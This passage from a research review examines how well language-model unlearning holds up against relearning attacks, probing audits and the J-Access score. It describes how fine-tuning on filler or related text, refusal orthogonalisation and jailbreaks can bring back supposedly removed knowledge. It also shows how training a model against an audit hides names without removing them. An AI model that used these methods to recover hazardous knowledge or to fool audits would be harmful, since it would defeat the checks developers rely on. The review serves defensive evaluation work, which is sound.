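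Experiments on image models show how much the comparison with a retrained model matters. *UNO* (2025) reports giving 50 steps of further training to image generators that had unlearned one class. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model then produced fewer images of the forgotten class than a retrained model given the same training, but on celebrity portraits, every one recovered more. Each result comes from a single run. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, made image classifiers recognise a forgotten class again by adjusting only the last layer, without using any real images. Several unlearning methods allowed substantial recovery, but only some of them allowed more than a model retrained without the class. For the others, the recovery may show only that a model that can distinguish many kinds of object easily learns one more.

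*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that the gain can also mislead when models start from different scores. A model that avoids the right option might start at 5 percent and rise to 25 percent simply by beginning to guess. The paper therefore compares the final scores of models that started at nearly the same level.

### Relearning Harry Potter

Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the published Harry Potter model on excerpts that contained the answers to some of their questions. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tried to bring back knowledge with text that did not contain the answers, a method they call benign relearning.

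For their first Harry Potter experiment, they trained a Llama 2 model further on the novels and on discussions of them, then applied Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning method. For the relearning step, they deleted every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from one of the novels and fine-tuned the unlearned model on some of the remaining text. GPT-4 wrote ten test questions whose answer is Hermione Granger, such as which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. Before relearning, the unlearned model answered that question with "Emily". After 400 steps of relearning, it answered "Hermione Granger", but after 1,600 steps it named another character, Dolores Umbridge. Relearning recovered Hermione's name in more than 70 percent of cases when the unlearning had been brief, but longer unlearning made the name harder to recover.

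Nobody would guess the name "Hermione Granger", and the training text did not include it, so the name must have survived in the weights. The experiment is weaker evidence that facts about her survived, because all ten questions have the same answer. A model that named her whenever someone asked about a pupil at Hogwarts would get a perfect score. Hu and colleagues report no control for this experiment. Their starting model, Llama 2, could hardly have served as a reference that had never been trained on the name, because its pretraining data almost certainly included it.

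The second experiment had a control. The researchers made Llama 2 memorise eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* and then applied several unlearning methods. For relearning, they used a GPT-4 essay about the main characters, which included details such as their birthdays and wands but no text from the paragraphs. They then gave the model the first halves of 15 passages of 80 words each to complete. Its continuations were much closer to the novel than before relearning, and one matched it word for word. Another was wrong but still drew on the memorised paragraphs. Where the novel describes Harry's memory of a murder, the model wrote about his owl with a beak full of frog, a detail from elsewhere in those paragraphs.

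The control was a Llama 2 model that had not memorised the paragraphs. Its word overlap with the novel was 0.145 before training on the same essay and 0.141 after. Training on the essay alone therefore does not teach a model the missing text, so the unlearned model must have retained at least part of it.

Hu and colleagues also ran a control on TOFU. They trained models on text that named only one book by each invented author, then asked for the titles of other books by the same author. A model that had never seen the full profiles produced none of those titles. The unlearned model succeeded 40 percent of the time after 30 steps of relearning but 20 percent after 60, so testing only at the end would have missed half of the recovery.

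They suggest that unlearning makes words less likely without breaking the associations between them. To test this, they had a model memorise lists of names in which "Anthony" was followed by "Mark", had it unlearn the lists, and retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, enough retraining brought back "Mark" in every test, but when it had appeared only once, "Mark" never came back. If they are right, Hermione's name should be among the easiest to recover, because it is so closely tied to Harry's and Ron's.

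Hu and colleagues conclude that relearning works better when the new text is related to the forgotten material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that sentence form matters more than subject. They made models forget the full names of invented authors. Further training on questions that asked for the names of different authors restored more of the forgotten names than training on other facts about the same authors.

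They also re-examined a benchmark in which text about Harry Potter had seemed to restore more knowledge of the series than either general text about wizards or "Lorem ipsum" filler. The larger collections of text had received more training steps. When they gave each collection the same number of steps and took the best result, the filler worked about as well as the Harry Potter text. Filler can't teach a model about Harry Potter, so this suggests that the knowledge survived. However, they measured recovery by word overlap with the original model's answers. Some of these unlearning methods can damage a model's fluency, so part of the rise in overlap may reflect a return to normal sentences. Filler also doesn't always work. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues on hazardous knowledge, gibberish left accuracy at 25 percent, the level of guessing, while relevant text raised it to 48 percent.

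A tester should include training text in the same form as the questions, because text that is only about the same subject may fail to recover knowledge that is still there.

### Deeb and Roger's test on separate facts

Deeb and Roger looked for facts so unrelated that a tester can train on hundreds of them without giving away the rest. Knowing that Juan Carlos became king of Spain in 1975, for example, does not help anyone date the release of Pac-Man. They used the years of twentieth-century events, unrelated academic subjects, a version of the WMDP questions without overlapping items, and birthdays of invented people. After unlearning the facts as plain text, they fine-tuned the model on 628 of them as multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others. They measured the result as

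recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after this training) / (accuracy of the original model after the same training)

For knowledge that the model had acquired in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with all three methods tested: GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers. In one experiment, a more aggressive version of RMU reduced accuracy on material the model should have kept to 25 percent, yet further training still brought back much of the forgotten knowledge.

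The recovery rate is not corrected for guessing. If the original model scores 80 percent on four-choice questions, a model that answers at random has an expected recovery rate of 25/80, or 31 percent. A reported rate of 88 percent would then mean that the unlearned model regained about 83 percent of the original model's above-chance accuracy, so correcting for guessing does not change the main finding.

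Deeb and Roger got a different result for the birthdays, which they had taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35 percent, close to what guessing would give. As a control, they took a model that had never learned the birthdays and trained it on some of them. It reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy on the rest. They had no such control for the pretrained facts and relied instead on those facts being unrelated to one another. They suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to remove. If so, TOFU and similar benchmarks make unlearning look more effective than it is on pretrained knowledge.

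The test is sensitive to small mistakes in its data. In an earlier version of the birthday data, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and further training recovered the forgotten information. After Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, further training no longer recovered most of the information when the unlearning method was GradDiff or training on wrong answers.

They also checked whether the test detects knowledge that is certainly present. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the layers that had learned the birthdays stayed the same. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays rose from 35 percent after unlearning to 83 percent after the relearning test. But a test that recovers nothing does not prove that the knowledge was removed. If a method hid each fact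 in a different part of the model, undoing the suppression of some facts might not reveal the others.

### Probing the internal states

Lynch and colleagues trained their probes to read a model's activations and pick the correct one of two trivia answers. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* trains probes to predict whether a text belongs to the material the model should forget. It trains one probe on the original model and one on the unlearned model, then estimates how much information about that label the two models share, which it calls residual knowledge. Residual knowledge can be at most one bit, because the label is yes or no. For a Llama model on TOFU, it was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.14 after SimNPO and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 for a retrained model.

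These estimates are rough. The information that unlearning removed and the information that remained should add up to what the original model contained, so the total should be the same for every method. But the reported totals range from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU.

Even an accurate probe does not show that the model can use what the probe finds. The probe may detect only that a text about an invented author is familiar to the model, when the model can no longer supply the author's birthplace. Because an auditor trains the probe on labelled examples, the probe may also learn a pattern in the activations that has no effect on what the model writes.

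A probe that finds nothing is equally inconclusive. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on RMU models even though jailbreaks can still extract knowledge from those models. RMU disrupts the activations that a probe reads. This may explain why the audit found less residual knowledge with RMU than with the other four methods, while Deeb and Roger recovered most of what RMU had supposedly removed. The two studies used different material, so the comparison is only suggestive.

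Residual knowledge is somewhat related to what attackers can recover. The audit compares it with the success of two attacks on three families of models. One attack fine-tunes the model on a few harmless examples, and the other, orthogonalisation, cancels a direction in its activations associated with refusal. The correlations are 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for orthogonalisation. For a variant of Min-K% Prob, they are only 0.24 to 0.51. A correlation of 0.71 would mean that residual knowledge accounts for about half of the variation in success. However, the paper's text describes the same figures as regression coefficients, which would not support that conclusion.

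### Predicting recovery with J-Access

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, propose an audit called J-Access that looks for forgotten words on their way to the output. They ask questions that point to a forgotten TOFU author without giving the name, and keep those to which the unlearned model does not reply with the name. They then translate the activations in its middle and late layers into tokens. For this they use a method called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how activations at one layer affect later ones on average. If part of the author's name is among the ten highest-ranked tokens at any of the places they check, they count the name as accessible. The score is

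J-Access = (A_unlearned − A_reference) / (A_original − A_reference)

A is the share of these questions for which the name is accessible in each model. Suppose A is 60 percent in the original model, 20 percent in the never-trained reference and 48 percent in the unlearned model. The score is then (48 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 0.7. A score of 1 means the names are as accessible as before unlearning, and 0 means they are no more accessible than in the reference.

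Song and colleagues applied the audit to 398 public models made with eight unlearning methods. In 85 percent of them, the forgotten names were more accessible than in the reference, and in 73 percent the difference was statistically significant. The median J-Access was 0.69, though it ranged from 0.00 for NPO to 1.00 for IdkNLL.

To see whether J-Access predicts recovery, the researchers fine-tuned a selection of the models on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested them on questions about others. They gave the reference model the same training and subtracted its recovery from each model's. The table shows the rank correlations between J-Access before the training and these differences.

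| What Song and colleagues compared with J-Access | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Recovery, all models they fine-tuned | +0.35 |
| Recovery, allowing for forgetting and general ability | +0.33 |
| Recovery, within each unlearning method | +0.45 |
| Recovery, with J-Access also counting words from the answers | +0.71 |
| Number of steps before knowledge returned | −0.70 |
| Recovery, only models that seemed to have forgotten | +0.18 |

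High scores were correlated with faster recovery and, more weakly, with greater recovery. They predicted recovery least well among models that had already passed the usual test of forgetting, where the correlation was only 0.18. A developer most needs the prediction for these models, because they are the ones it might release.

The score could not predict which facts would return. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it reached 0.504 in the version the researchers had fixed in advance and 0.555 in another. They suggest that unlearning blocks a route shared by many facts, so retraining on a few reopens it for the rest. A particular person therefore can't be sure from a low score that a model has lost the facts about them.

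### Training against a test

If a low J-Access score is associated with less recovery, a developer might try to improve unlearning by training the model to lower it. Song and colleagues added a penalty for accessible names to the unlearning process and made three models at each of three settings. The table also gives the Unlearning Depth Score, a separate measure of removal based on transplanting activations between models. Higher values mean more thorough removal.

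| Weight of the penalty | J-Access | Unlearning Depth Score | Share of facts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.283 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.347 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.387 |

The strongest penalty lowered J-Access by 0.12, but the share of facts that returned after fine-tuning rose by more than a third, and the separate measure of removal hardly changed. The penalty had apparently hidden the names from the audit without removing them. With only three models per setting, the size of the rise is uncertain, but there is no sign that recovery fell. By contrast, versions of GradDiff and RMU that did well on the separate measure had J-Access scores below 0.1, and almost none of the facts returned. A low score can therefore accompany real removal, but it stops being good evidence of removal once someone has trained the model to produce it.

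The same problem can affect any published test if a developer deliberately trains against it. It can also arise if the developer uses the test's results to search for good training parameters, as Eldan and Russinovich did with their completion prompts.

Relearning tests can also miss hidden knowledge, because some unlearning methods try to make later fine-tuning less effective. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise. After trying many learning rates and lengths of training, they recovered about as much as they got by fine-tuning the original model. A public test with one fixed learning rate might have missed this. Testers can keep some material private until the model is final, vary the settings of the attack, and confirm a good score with a different kind of test.

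### When suppression is enough

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that removal is a stricter standard than some uses require. Thaker and colleagues argue for filters on this basis, since people who can only send prompts to a model can't fine-tune it or inspect its activations. Hu and colleagues describe prompt filters and similar guardrails as a simple defence even against their relearning attack, because someone who has retrained the model must still send it a question, which the filter can block.

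An audit can also help suppress remaining knowledge. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* uses its probes to identify questions on which knowledge may remain, and has the model decline to answer them. For the RMU model, this raised TOFU's forgetting score from 0.72 to 0.83 and lowered its general ability score from 0.51 to 0.49.

Suppressing knowledge is adequate only while the company controls access to the model. Hu and colleagues point out that some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an interface, which could let it relearn the knowledge even if the weights stay private. Suppression must also withstand jailbreaks, and Deeb and Roger warn that developers tend to overestimate how well it resists them.
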